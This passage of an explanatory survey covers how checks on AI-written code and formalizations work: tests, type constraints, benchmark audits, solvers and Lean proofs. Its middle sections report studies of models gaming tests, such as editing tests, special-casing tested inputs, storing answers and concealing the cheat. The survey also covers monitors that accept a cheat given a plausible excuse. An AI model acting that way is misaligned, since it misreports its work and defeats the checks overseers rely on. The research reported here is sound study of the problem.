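The agent would normally stop here and report success, but the third version is still wrong in two ways. JavaScript's `sort` compares values as text unless given a comparison function, so it puts 10 before 2. Given 10, 9 and 2, the function sorts them as 10, 2, 9 and returns 2 instead of 9. It also mishandles lists of even length, where the median is the mean of the two middle values. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, it returns 3 instead of 2.5.

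### What a pass establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | Third version of `median` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parsing | The text follows the language's grammar | Passes |
| Type checking | Each operation gets the type of value it expects, on every path through the program | Passes |
| One run | The program returned this value for this input, in this environment | Returns 2 for 3, 1, 2 |
| Test suite | The program gives the expected result for every input in the suite | Passes its only test |
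| Static analysis | The code contains none of the faulty patterns that the analyser looks for | An available rule flags `sort()` without a comparison, but nothing flags the even-length fault |

Chiatti and colleagues group compiling, running and unit testing together as empirical checks that filter out invalid output, with formal verification as the more advanced kind. Type checking differs from running or testing code because it covers all inputs instead of one at a time, but it establishes less about each. Even this weaker guarantee can have exceptions. For example, `median` returns `undefined`, which isn't a number, when given an empty list, yet TypeScript accepts the function unless the developer turns on a stricter option.

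A test suite is a list of inputs x₁, x₂, … with expected outputs y₁, y₂, …, and a program f passes if f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every pair. The user wants a program that matches some intended function g on every possible input. To conclude that a passing program does this, one has to assume that the expected outputs are right (yᵢ = g(xᵢ)) and that f matches g on all other inputs. No finite number of examples can guarantee the second assumption, because a program could pass by storing the pairs and looking them up.

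*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, each with tests that the agent can see and others that it can't. On one task, OpenAI's Codex agent was supposed to write a C compiler but instead wrote a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones.

Tests specify only part of what a program should do. They are even weaker if the model writes them itself, because it may repeat its own misunderstanding. A model that takes the upper of the two middle values as the median would probably write a test that expects 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, instead of 2.5.

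### How much the feedback helps

Software can apply a compiler's rules before the program is finished. Constrained decoding, which the previous section described for tool schemas, blocks tokens that would break a format. Mündler, He and colleagues extended it to types in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025). Whenever the model proposes a token, their software checks whether the program so far, with that token added, could still be completed into a correctly typed program. If it couldn't, the software sets the token's probability to zero and draws again. An ordinary compiler can't do this because it checks only complete programs.

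In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` takes text. On its own, CodeLlama 34B closes the call, which causes a type error. The software searches for operations that turn a number into text and finds `.toString()` among them, and the model continues with that.

The tests covered six open models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote programs from a description, compile errors fell by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Perfect enforcement of grammar alone would have removed only 9.0% and 4.8%, because most of the errors were type errors.

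The share of programs that passed their unit tests rose much less, by an average of 3.5% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. That model had only 17 compile errors in 636 attempts, so preventing them could help few programs. Programs that compile can also be incorrect. The constraint made 26 of Gemma 2 27B's failing programs compile, and 17 of those passed their tests.

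The median example shows why the other nine might fail. The rule would stop the model from ending the line after `.toFixed(1)`, but it would allow `.toFixed(1).length`, which is a number unrelated to the median. The technique also made generation 39% to 52% slower.

The same study tested repair by giving each model 292 HumanEval programs that had failed to compile, along with the compiler's error messages. In one attempt, Qwen2.5 32B got all but 36 to compile, and 65.4% of its repairs passed the tests. Gemma 2 2B left 194 that still didn't compile, and only 11.6% of its repairs passed. Adding type constraints raised these pass rates to 71.2% and 20.9%. Both models received the same messages, so the difference came from how well each could use them. Mündler and colleagues didn't run the repairs without the messages, which would have shown how much the messages helped.

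All six models are old now, and stronger ones make fewer type errors on short problems. The technique probably still helps most in strict or rarely used languages. It also needs access to the model's token probabilities.

*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write code, read its output and then continue. The stronger models more often checked intermediate results, abandoned attempts that weren't working and reasoned backwards from the goal. Strong and weak models split problems into parts equally often.

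To test whether these habits improve results, the researchers trained three models on examples that contained them. Two improved, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gained 6.3% from imitation training and 10.7% from reinforcement learning, compared with the same training without the habits. The third, Qwen3-8B, got worse. The habits seem worth teaching to some models, but this comparison doesn't measure what the interpreter contributes. PAL's older comparison of written reasoning with Python programs comes closer to measuring that.

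Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how much models' pass rates improved when they could resubmit their work after learning which tests had failed. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug fixes in open-source Python projects. Averaged over the models, the pass rate rose modestly, from 80% with a single submission to 83% with several. This measure counts a program as correct if it passes the tests.

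### When the tests are wrong

Each SWE-bench problem pairs a bug report with tests from the developers' fix. Some of these tests must fail before the fix and pass after it, and others check that nothing else has broken. In the standard version, the model doesn't see any of these tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. This subset became a standard measure of coding ability.

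OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests, the problem description or both in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that the description didn't mention. One test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails at once.
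- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour. One bug report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and it comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress. Because the auditors started from failures, they were well placed to find tests that reject correct code but could easily miss tests that accept incorrect code.

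Faulty tests can even reward a model for what it remembers from training instead of how well it programs. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. The model passed because it had seen the project's later history in training, and in its written reasoning it recalled that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

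OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher flagged 200 tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 249. This audit did look for weak tests. The engineers chose low coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' figure was 4.1%.

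The best models had scored 80.3% on this benchmark, but a model that passed every sound task and every task with weak tests would score only 75% to 77%, depending on whose labels one uses. So some passes must have come from tasks with overly strict tests or with vague or misleading descriptions. Models may have passed a few of these by guessing well. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

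OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, but it published the tests' faults in enough detail for others to check, and the audits also cast doubt on its own high scores. Developers therefore can't treat a failing test as proof that a program is wrong. An agent told to keep repairing code until every test passes may change a correct program to fit a bad test.

### Satisfying the check instead of the request

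ImpossibleBench measures how often models do that. Zhong and colleagues took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles, and had a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the task. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. For example, a test might require `median` to return 3 instead of 2 for the numbers 3, 1 and 2. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results for the same input. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that both the developers' fix and the unchanged program failed the altered tests.

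The instructions were to follow the description, to stop and explain if the tests contradicted it, and not to edit the tests. Any pass therefore counts as cheating, and a model that follows the instructions should score 0%. The models mostly cheated by changing the tests or by writing code that treated the tested case differently from all others.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Models cheated far less on the puzzles, and GPT-5's rate on the one-off version was 2.9%. Models with higher scores on the normal tasks generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard tasks. The feedback raised the pass rate on normal tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also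 raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

Even this benchmark has faulty tests. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the altered test files were broken and, for instance, no longer compiled. The published rates are probably somewhat off as a result, but it's hard to tell in which direction.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) repeated the puzzle version with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Claude Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Haiku is the smallest of the three and Opus the largest, so here cheating didn't simply rise with ability. None of the models passed a conflicting task, and all of Sonnet's cheats were on one-off tasks, where its rate was 43%.

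This is much higher than GPT-5's 2.9%, but the two studies used different instructions and tools, so the figures don't show that newer models are worse. Ghosh is also the study's only author, and all three models in this comparison come from one company.

A model may cheat before any honest attempt has failed. Of 55 cheats that Ghosh examined, 16 were in the first version of the program, before the model had run any test. The number of failed runs in a row was no better than chance at predicting whether a run ended in cheating. Ghosh planned this analysis only after collecting the data, so it is weaker evidence than the rates, but it suggests that limiting repair attempts would prevent only some of the cheating.

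Cheating, which here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, also makes a model's capability hard to measure. METR, a research organization, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual method. The estimate was more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes and 71 hours when it discarded them. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

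METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Even the lowest has a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours, and discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Based on other benchmark results, METR believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which is hard to reconcile with the 270-hour figure. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR states that this didn't change its conclusions.

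### What reduces cheating

Changing the instructions is the cheapest measure, and its effect varies widely:

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, conflicting puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call a person | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
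| Option to stop and call a person | o3, conflicting SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
| Notice that an AI will review the session | Claude Sonnet 5.5, one-off puzzles | 22 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| The sentence "This session is recorded." | Claude Sonnet 5.5, one-off puzzles | 22 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Instruction not to special-case the tests | Claude Sonnet 5.5, one-off puzzles | 22 of 60 | 1 of 60 |

The first four rows come from Zhong and colleagues and the last three from Ghosh. None of the added sentences measurably changed Sonnet's results on the normal tasks. The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models. A developer should therefore test the wording on the model they use, with a few deliberately impossible tasks.

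When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, cheating on SWE-bench fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the normal tasks because they had less information about what the program should do. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the normal tasks, though a model could still write code that works only for the tested cases.

A developer can also show the agent some tests and hide others, as SpecBench does. The hidden tests show when an agent has fitted its code to the visible ones, though they don't prevent it. Nearly every agent in the study passed almost all the visible tests, but the pass rate of Anthropic's Claude Code was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gap tended to be wider in bigger programs. For every tenfold increase in code, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points, although size explained only about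 a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", but cheating doesn't explain all of it. The hidden tests are also harder, because they combine features that the visible tests check one at a time. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its separately written features didn't work together. Deliberate exploits were rare by the researchers' own classification.

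The harness, the search program around the agent, can add to the problem. In the run that produced the fake C compiler, the agent had earlier written a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The harness chose the fake, a table of stored answers, because it scored higher on the visible tests. Selecting on hidden tests would have avoided this, but a harness that uses the same hidden tests to choose among hundreds of versions will gradually favour programs that happen to fit those tests too.

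**Generated inputs.** A developer can have a program generate many random inputs instead of writing each test by hand. For `median`, any list of even length whose values are all different exposes the fault, because the function always returns one of the values in the list, while the true median lies strictly between two of them.

A tester may not know what each answer should be. They can compare the program with a second one that is slower but simpler and easy to check, or they can test a general property, such as that at least half the values are no greater than the returned median and at least half are no smaller. This property catches the sorting fault, since for 10, 9 and 2 the function returns 2, and only one of the three values is that small. It misses the even-length fault, because the function returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, and 3 satisfies the property. A property, like a single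 example, is only a partial specification, though a broader one.

SpecBench offers indirect evidence on how much broader tests help. Adding visible tests that combined several features cut the gap on the database task from 35 to 9 points, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed it on several other tasks. More tests seem to help when the agent can do the work and lacks only the information. The agent could read these tests in advance, whereas random inputs generated after it has finished would be harder to fit.

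A harness can flag every edit to a test file for a person to approve. How much cheating this catches depends on the model. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, edits to the tests made up more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, but GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. A reviewer also has to read the program, because this check would have missed all 55 cheats in Ghosh's study, none of which left an edited test behind.

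Language models can do some of that reading. In ImpossibleBench, two Claude models acting as reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where changes can span several files. Some of the cheating they missed came with a plausible excuse. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 made a change that contradicted the task and justified it as "backward compatibility", which the reviewer accepted.

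In Ghosh's study, a Sonnet 5.5 reviewer caught all 55 cheats and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, while a set of fixed rules caught 27 of the cheats. The programs tested were single functions and the cheats were obvious, so the reviewer may not catch every cheat in a large codebase.

Ghosh also had the harness request a final report to the user, and the models disclosed the special case in all 55 of those runs. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 runs. The extra message takes little effort to add, but a developer can't assume that every model will disclose such behaviour when asked, since METR lists concealing misbehaviour among the tendencies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

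## Translating problems for solvers and proof checkers

Compilers and tests check a program after the model has written it, whereas a solver can do the reasoning for the model. The model translates the request into logic or code, called a formalization, and the solver works out what follows from it. With a proof checker such as Lean, the model usually writes both the formal statement and its proof, and the checker verifies every step.

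Solvers and proof checkers are normally sound, but only for the formula they receive, so a mistake in translating the problem carries over into the answer.

### What a solver can return

When a solver searches for values that meet a set of constraints, it returns one of three results:

- *Satisfiable* means that at least one set of values meets all the constraints. The solver usually returns an example.
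- *Unsatisfiable* means that no set of values meets them all.
- *Unknown* means that the solver stopped without finding out, because it ran out of time or because its methods can't settle that kind of problem.

The user's question first has to be turned into constraints. Let P be the premises and Q the claim to be checked. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that Q could be true if P and Q are satisfiable together. Q must be true if P and not-Q are unsatisfiable together, because then no situation makes the premises true and the claim false. An agent that uses the first test when it needs the second will report a claim that is only possible as certain.

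### One rule, two formulas

Suppose a manager's rule is "Ana may work Monday only if Ben does". Let A stand for "Ana works Monday" and B for "Ben works Monday". The correct formula is A → B, which means that if Ana works, Ben works too. Ben is on leave, so the model adds not-B. The manager asks whether Ana may work, so the model also adds A and calls the solver. A and A → B together require B, which contradicts not-B. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", and the agent correctly answers no.

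Now suppose the model reverses the rule and writes B → A. This formula restricts Ana only when Ben works, and Ben isn't working. Setting A to true and B to false meets every constraint, so the solver returns "satisfiable", which is again correct for the formula it was given, and the agent wrongly answers yes.

| Ana works | Ben works | Under A → B | Under B → A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
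| Yes | No | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No | Yes | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No | No | Allowed | Allowed |

A reader who knows the notation can find the mistake in the trace, but not in the solver's output.

The model can also write premises that contradict each other, such as that Ben is on leave and that he works every Monday. The solver then returns "unsatisfiable" for every query. The agent would tell the manager that Ana can't work, and it could use the "must be true" pattern to prove any claim. A harness can catch this by first running the solver on the premises alone and checking that it returns "satisfiable".

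### Early systems and current accuracy

Three systems from 2023 established this approach. In Logic-LM (Pan et al.), the model translates a problem into symbolic form and uses the solver's error messages to repair formulas that won't run. In LINC (Olausson et al.), the model writes several translations into first-order logic, which can express statements about all or some objects, and the system takes a majority vote on the results. In SatLM (Ye et al.), the model states what must be true and the solver finds the answer, so the model doesn't have to write out the steps as it does in PAL.

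A formalization may not run, or it may run but mean the wrong thing. Researchers therefore report both an execution rate, which is the share of problems with a formalization that runs, and the accuracy on those problems. If the remaining problems count as wrong, overall accuracy is the product of the two.

Ni and colleagues give both rates for AR-LSAT, a set of analytical reasoning questions from the US Law School Admission Test that resemble the roster problem. The table includes CLOVER, a 2025 system that translates sentences piece by piece, and their own system, Draft-and-Prune. Draft-and-Prune writes several formalizations of each question and keeps only those under which exactly one answer option fits, so formalizations must also pass that test to count toward its execution rate. All figures are percentages.

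| System | Model | Runs | Right when it runs | Right overall | Same model reasoning in words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic-LM | GPT-4 | 32.6 | 60.0 | 19.6 | 35.1 |
| CLOVER | GPT-4o | 59.7 | 78.3 | 46.8 | 36.1 |
| Draft-and-Prune, 20 attempts | GPT-4 | 91.7 | 85.5 | 78.4 | 35.1 |
| Draft-and-Prune, 10 attempts | DeepSeek-R1 | 99.5 | 94.3 | 93.8 | 83.0 |
| Draft-and-Prune, 10 attempts | Kimi K2.5 | 99.1 | 96.3 | 95.4 | 95.7 |

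GPT-4 did worse with Logic-LM than when it reasoned in words, even though the solver made no mistakes. On three easier benchmarks, Logic-LM scored between 79% and 88%, and it beat reasoning in words on two of them.

The newer models produce a formalization that runs for nearly every problem, and most of their remaining errors come from formulas with the wrong meaning. DeepSeek-R1 failed to produce a valid formalization on 0.5% of the questions but got a wrong answer from a valid one on 5.7%.

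The solver also helps less as models improve. It added 11 points for DeepSeek-R1 and nothing for Kimi K2.5. The 11 points slightly overstate the benefit, because the table compares ten formalizations with a single attempt in words. But when Ni and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash the same number of attempts with each method, formalization still did much better. For a model like Kimi K2.5, the main reason to use a solver on such puzzles is that a person can check the formula.

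### Running formulas with the wrong meaning

Legal questions are harder to formalize than exam puzzles. *Know Your Limits* (2026) had five models translate legal reasoning problems into Python code for an SMT solver, which handles formulas that combine logic with arithmetic and other kinds of data. Each model had three chances to repair code that failed. A program counted as invalid if it still didn't work or if its premises contradicted each other.

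| Model family | Invalid programs (%) | Wrong classifications (%) | Wrong despite a valid program (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 0 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| GPT | 6.1 | 39.7 | At least 33.6 |
| Qwen | 15.6 | 51.7 | At least 36.1 |
| DeepSeek | 23.6 | 54.7 | At least 31.1 |
| Llama | 28.7 | 63.2 | At least 34.5 |

The last column subtracts the invalid programs from the errors. This gives the minimum number of errors from valid programs, since it assumes that every invalid program was counted as an error. Claude produced no invalid programs, yet a quarter of its classifications were wrong, so a perfect execution rate is clearly weak evidence of accuracy here. Some of these errors may reflect disputed readings of the law instead of faulty translations.

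Whether a translation runs often depends on the model and the output format, both of which a developer can change. In one set of tests in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), models wrote constraints for three Python libraries. Of the 1,258 execution errors, 1,257 came from one model, qwen3-coder-next.

A proof checker's error messages help models write formalizations that compile, but they help much less with getting the meaning right. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) found that letting models work in a loop with the checker raised the share of formalizations that compiled but not the share that were correct. Most of the incorrect ones that compiled had the right form but weren't equivalent to the original.

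One typical mistake is to translate an update in a program as an equation in logic. In the programming language C, `x = x + 1` increases x by one, but in logic it means that a number equals itself plus one, which is impossible. This mistake is especially harmful because a solver given an impossible equation as a premise will accept any conclusion. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), which had a model translate informal arguments about programs into logic, reports this kind of confusion. Manual inspection found 83.3% of the sampled translations accurate.

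### Sudoku: from solving errors to reading errors

Some researchers train a neural network to solve constraint problems without a solver. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, argue against this where the rules are explicit and breaking them has serious consequences. Their main evidence is a comparison of published Sudoku results.

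SATNet, a 2019 neural network, is designed to learn constraints, such as the rules of Sudoku, from examples. It solved 98.3% of test puzzles that started with 31 to 42 digits, like those in its training, but only 3.2% of puzzles that started with 17 to 34. The rules were the same in both tests, so SATNet had evidently learned patterns that worked on familiar puzzles rather than the rules themselves.

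In NeurASP (2020), a neural network reads the digits from images of Sudoku boards, and a solver fills in the rest using rules that people wrote. After the network was trained on only 25 examples, the completed boards satisfied every constraint, given the digits it had read. The solver follows the rules however few starting digits a board has.

The two systems' scores measure different things. SATNet's is the share of puzzles solved, while NeurASP's 100% assumes the network read the digits correctly. If the network reads a 1 as a 7, the solver may complete the wrong puzzle without breaking any rules. If the network read each digit correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would read all the digits of a 36-digit puzzle correctly with probability 0.99³⁶, or about 70%. The system could return the wrong board about 30% of the time and still score 100% for satisfying constraints.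 Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the errors now come from reading the puzzle rather than solving it.

Sudoku makes many reading errors easy to catch. If a misread digit puts two 7s in one row, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", so the harness can detect that something went wrong. *Casper* (2026) uses the rules to correct such errors, adjusting the probabilities for each cell so that no row, column or box contains the same digit twice. On puzzles with handwritten digits, this corrected almost 95% of the network's reading errors.

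The roster offers no such help, because both versions of the rule fit the other facts. Sudoku also makes the method look better than it is for a more basic reason. Its rules are complete and never change, so a programmer can write them once and no model has to translate them. The roster's rule is given in English, so the agent can misread both the rule and the facts.

Kong and colleagues consider the objection that real constraints are too messy for this approach. They reply that a system can enforce the rules it has and leave the rest to a neural network, calculate a penalty for each unmet preference, and report when no solution exists. These are good answers for incomplete or conflicting rules, but they don't help with a mistranslated rule.

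Kong and colleagues also argue that a model can translate requests for a solver without losing the guarantee, as long as a sound checker makes the final check. But the guarantee then covers only the translated constraints, so the reversed roster rule would pass. They do list wrong formulations among the known failures of tool-using agents. They further propose making the checker compulsory for every answer, which concerns how far to trust a finished result.

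### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean's kernel is the small core program that checks proofs. If it accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from the axioms, and a reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. This can save a lot of work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results, each with a formal proof that a model wrote in Lean. The accompanying document is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

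A reader who relies on Lean still has to check three things:

- The statement must have the right assumptions and the right conclusion. An extra assumption can make a hard theorem trivial.
- The definitions must mean what the reader expects. A familiar word can have an unfamiliar formal definition.
- The axioms must be acceptable. A Lean file can add an axiom, which Lean then accepts without proof, and the placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. The command `#print axioms` lists everything that a theorem assumes.

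*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a misleading definition. The original statement is that a nonempty set G of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two of its matrices and the inverse of each one. An agent translated this almost word for word into Lean, and the translation compiled.

But some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines the inverse of such a matrix as zero. Let G contain only the zero matrix. Zero times zero is zero, and under Mathlib's definition the inverse of zero is also zero, so G meets both conditions. It doesn't contain the identity matrix, so the formal statement is false. The original statement relied on the unstated assumption that every matrix in G has an inverse.

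A formal statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous than a false one, because its proof succeeds, whereas a false statement has no proof and someone will probably notice the problem eventually. This happened in February 2022, when OpenAI announced a system that had proved a number of mathematics problems in Lean. A reader noticed that one line of a formal statement defined a function f when it should have defined g. Polu (2022), who worked on the project, confirmed on the Lean community's chat forum that the statement was wrong and much easier than the intended problem. The proof was valid, but only for the incorrect statement. Student contractors had written the formal statements, so the mistranslation was a human error.

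### How often formal statements are wrong

Zhang and colleagues measured how often language models mistranslated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The models did not have to prove the statements. A translation passed if it compiled and two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original.

An agent built on GPT-5.2, with search, a drafting tool and Lean's error messages, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements but passed for only 57.7%. Three people reviewed the 67 translations that compiled but failed, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong. At least 23.8% of all the statements therefore had translations that were valid Lean but had the wrong meaning.

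Much of both the success and the failure came from the error messages. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 passed. With the error messages alone, 203 compiled and 127 passed. The messages made the model more useful overall, but they also raised the number of translations that compiled but failed from 9 to 76, replacing many compilation errors with failures that are harder to notice.

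Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra's translations compiled for 94.3% of the statements and Claude Opus 5.5's for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, as the only judge, passed 83.3% for each. A further review by two models attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors and most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. But nobody reviewed the translations that passed, so the models' true error rates are unknown. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training. Opus 5.5 also helped review its own translations.

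Even experts make mistakes when translating research mathematics. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand, and reviewed every translation in depth. They then had two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, audit the translations. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50. For another 7, they found that the published theorems were false as written because the papers had left out assumptions, mostly trivial ones.

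The researchers fixed the 11 mistakes before releasing the 50 statements. By 2 October 2026, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of them. Without these fixes, some of those teams might have proved the wrong theorem.

Browning and colleagues also report that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had received 511 fixes for mistranslations. These figures don't give an error rate, because one statement can need several fixes and others may still contain undiscovered mistakes.

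### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors.

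Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A complete Lean version of the argument would have failed at the false step.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims, among other changes. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and one of Browning's co-authors, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

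In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that had not been verified in Lean.

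For the other 42%, Lean can rule out a sign error in the proofs, but someone still has to compare each formal statement with the claim in the manuscript. Browning and colleagues found mistakes in their own expert translations, so this comparison is worth making, although the error rate in OpenAI's collection could be higher or lower.

### Testing the remedies

The easiest check is to translate the formula back into words. For B → A, the harness could show the manager "If Ben works Monday, Ana must work too", which is clearly a different rule. A fixed template is safer than a language model here, because a model that has also seen the original sentence may repeat what the manager meant instead of translating the formula. Templates work well for short rules but produce unreadable sentences for long ones.

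Zhang and colleagues measured how well language models can check a translation by comparing the original with the formal version, a more direct method than back-translation. Their two-judge test agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 91.5% of 59 translations by a separate system, Aristotle. Agreement is lower on harder cases. In *Sage* (2026), an automated check agreed with the human majority on 71.1% of 45 translations, most of which the researchers had chosen because they were difficult to judge.

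Such checks can also detect a difference and wrongly accept it. In *Fyan* (2026), an automated audit of 300 Lean statements missed 46 that didn't match their sources. In all 46, the audit had recorded the difference but classified it as an acceptable change of form. When the researchers rechecked all 300 statements by a single standard, they also found 56 that the existing labels had wrongly marked as consistent.

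As translations improve, a growing share of the alarms will be false. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, f the share of correct ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of rejections that are real errors as

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

If f and m are both 10%, 79% of rejections are real errors when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% are when 1% of the translations are wrong. *Fyan* accepts false alarms because each one only leads to another round of translation. They are more of a problem if a person has to review each one.

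Another remedy is to write several formalizations and compare them. Ni and colleagues found that voting alone adds little. With GPT-4 on AR-LSAT, a single formalization gave the right answer 41.8% of the time, and a vote among twenty raised this to only 45.1%. Accuracy reached 78.4% when the system voted only among formalizations under which exactly one answer option fitted.

That large gain depends on the exam format, which guarantees exactly one right option. In the roster example, A → B gives a clear no and B → A gives a clear yes, so neither would be discarded. The formalizations also aren't fully independent, since the same model wrote them all. If the model usually reverses "only if", the reversed rule will win the vote.

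A solver can make better use of the disagreement by searching for a case that one formula allows and the other forbids. For the two roster formulas, it could return the case where Ben works and Ana doesn't. The harness can then ask the manager, "May Ben work Monday without Ana?" A yes rules out the reversed formula, and the manager can answer without knowing formal logic.

Comparing Lean statements this way is harder. Zhang and colleagues searched automatically for proofs that pairs of accepted translations were equivalent. They found proofs for 113 of 183 pairs. The other 70 are undecided, because a failed search doesn't show that two statements differ.

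Test cases can check a specification as well as a program. For each roster rule, the manager could give one case it should forbid and one it should allow. Ana's rule should forbid her working without Ben, but the reversed formula allows it. In Lean, the zero matrix would have exposed the faulty statement about inverses.

Browning and colleagues used this idea in their audits by asking AI models to try special cases of the definitions and to look for a simple proof or disproof of each theorem. An easy proof of a hard result suggests a mistranslation. The models also read the statements and papers for discrepancies, so the 11 mistakes found can't all be attributed to test cases.

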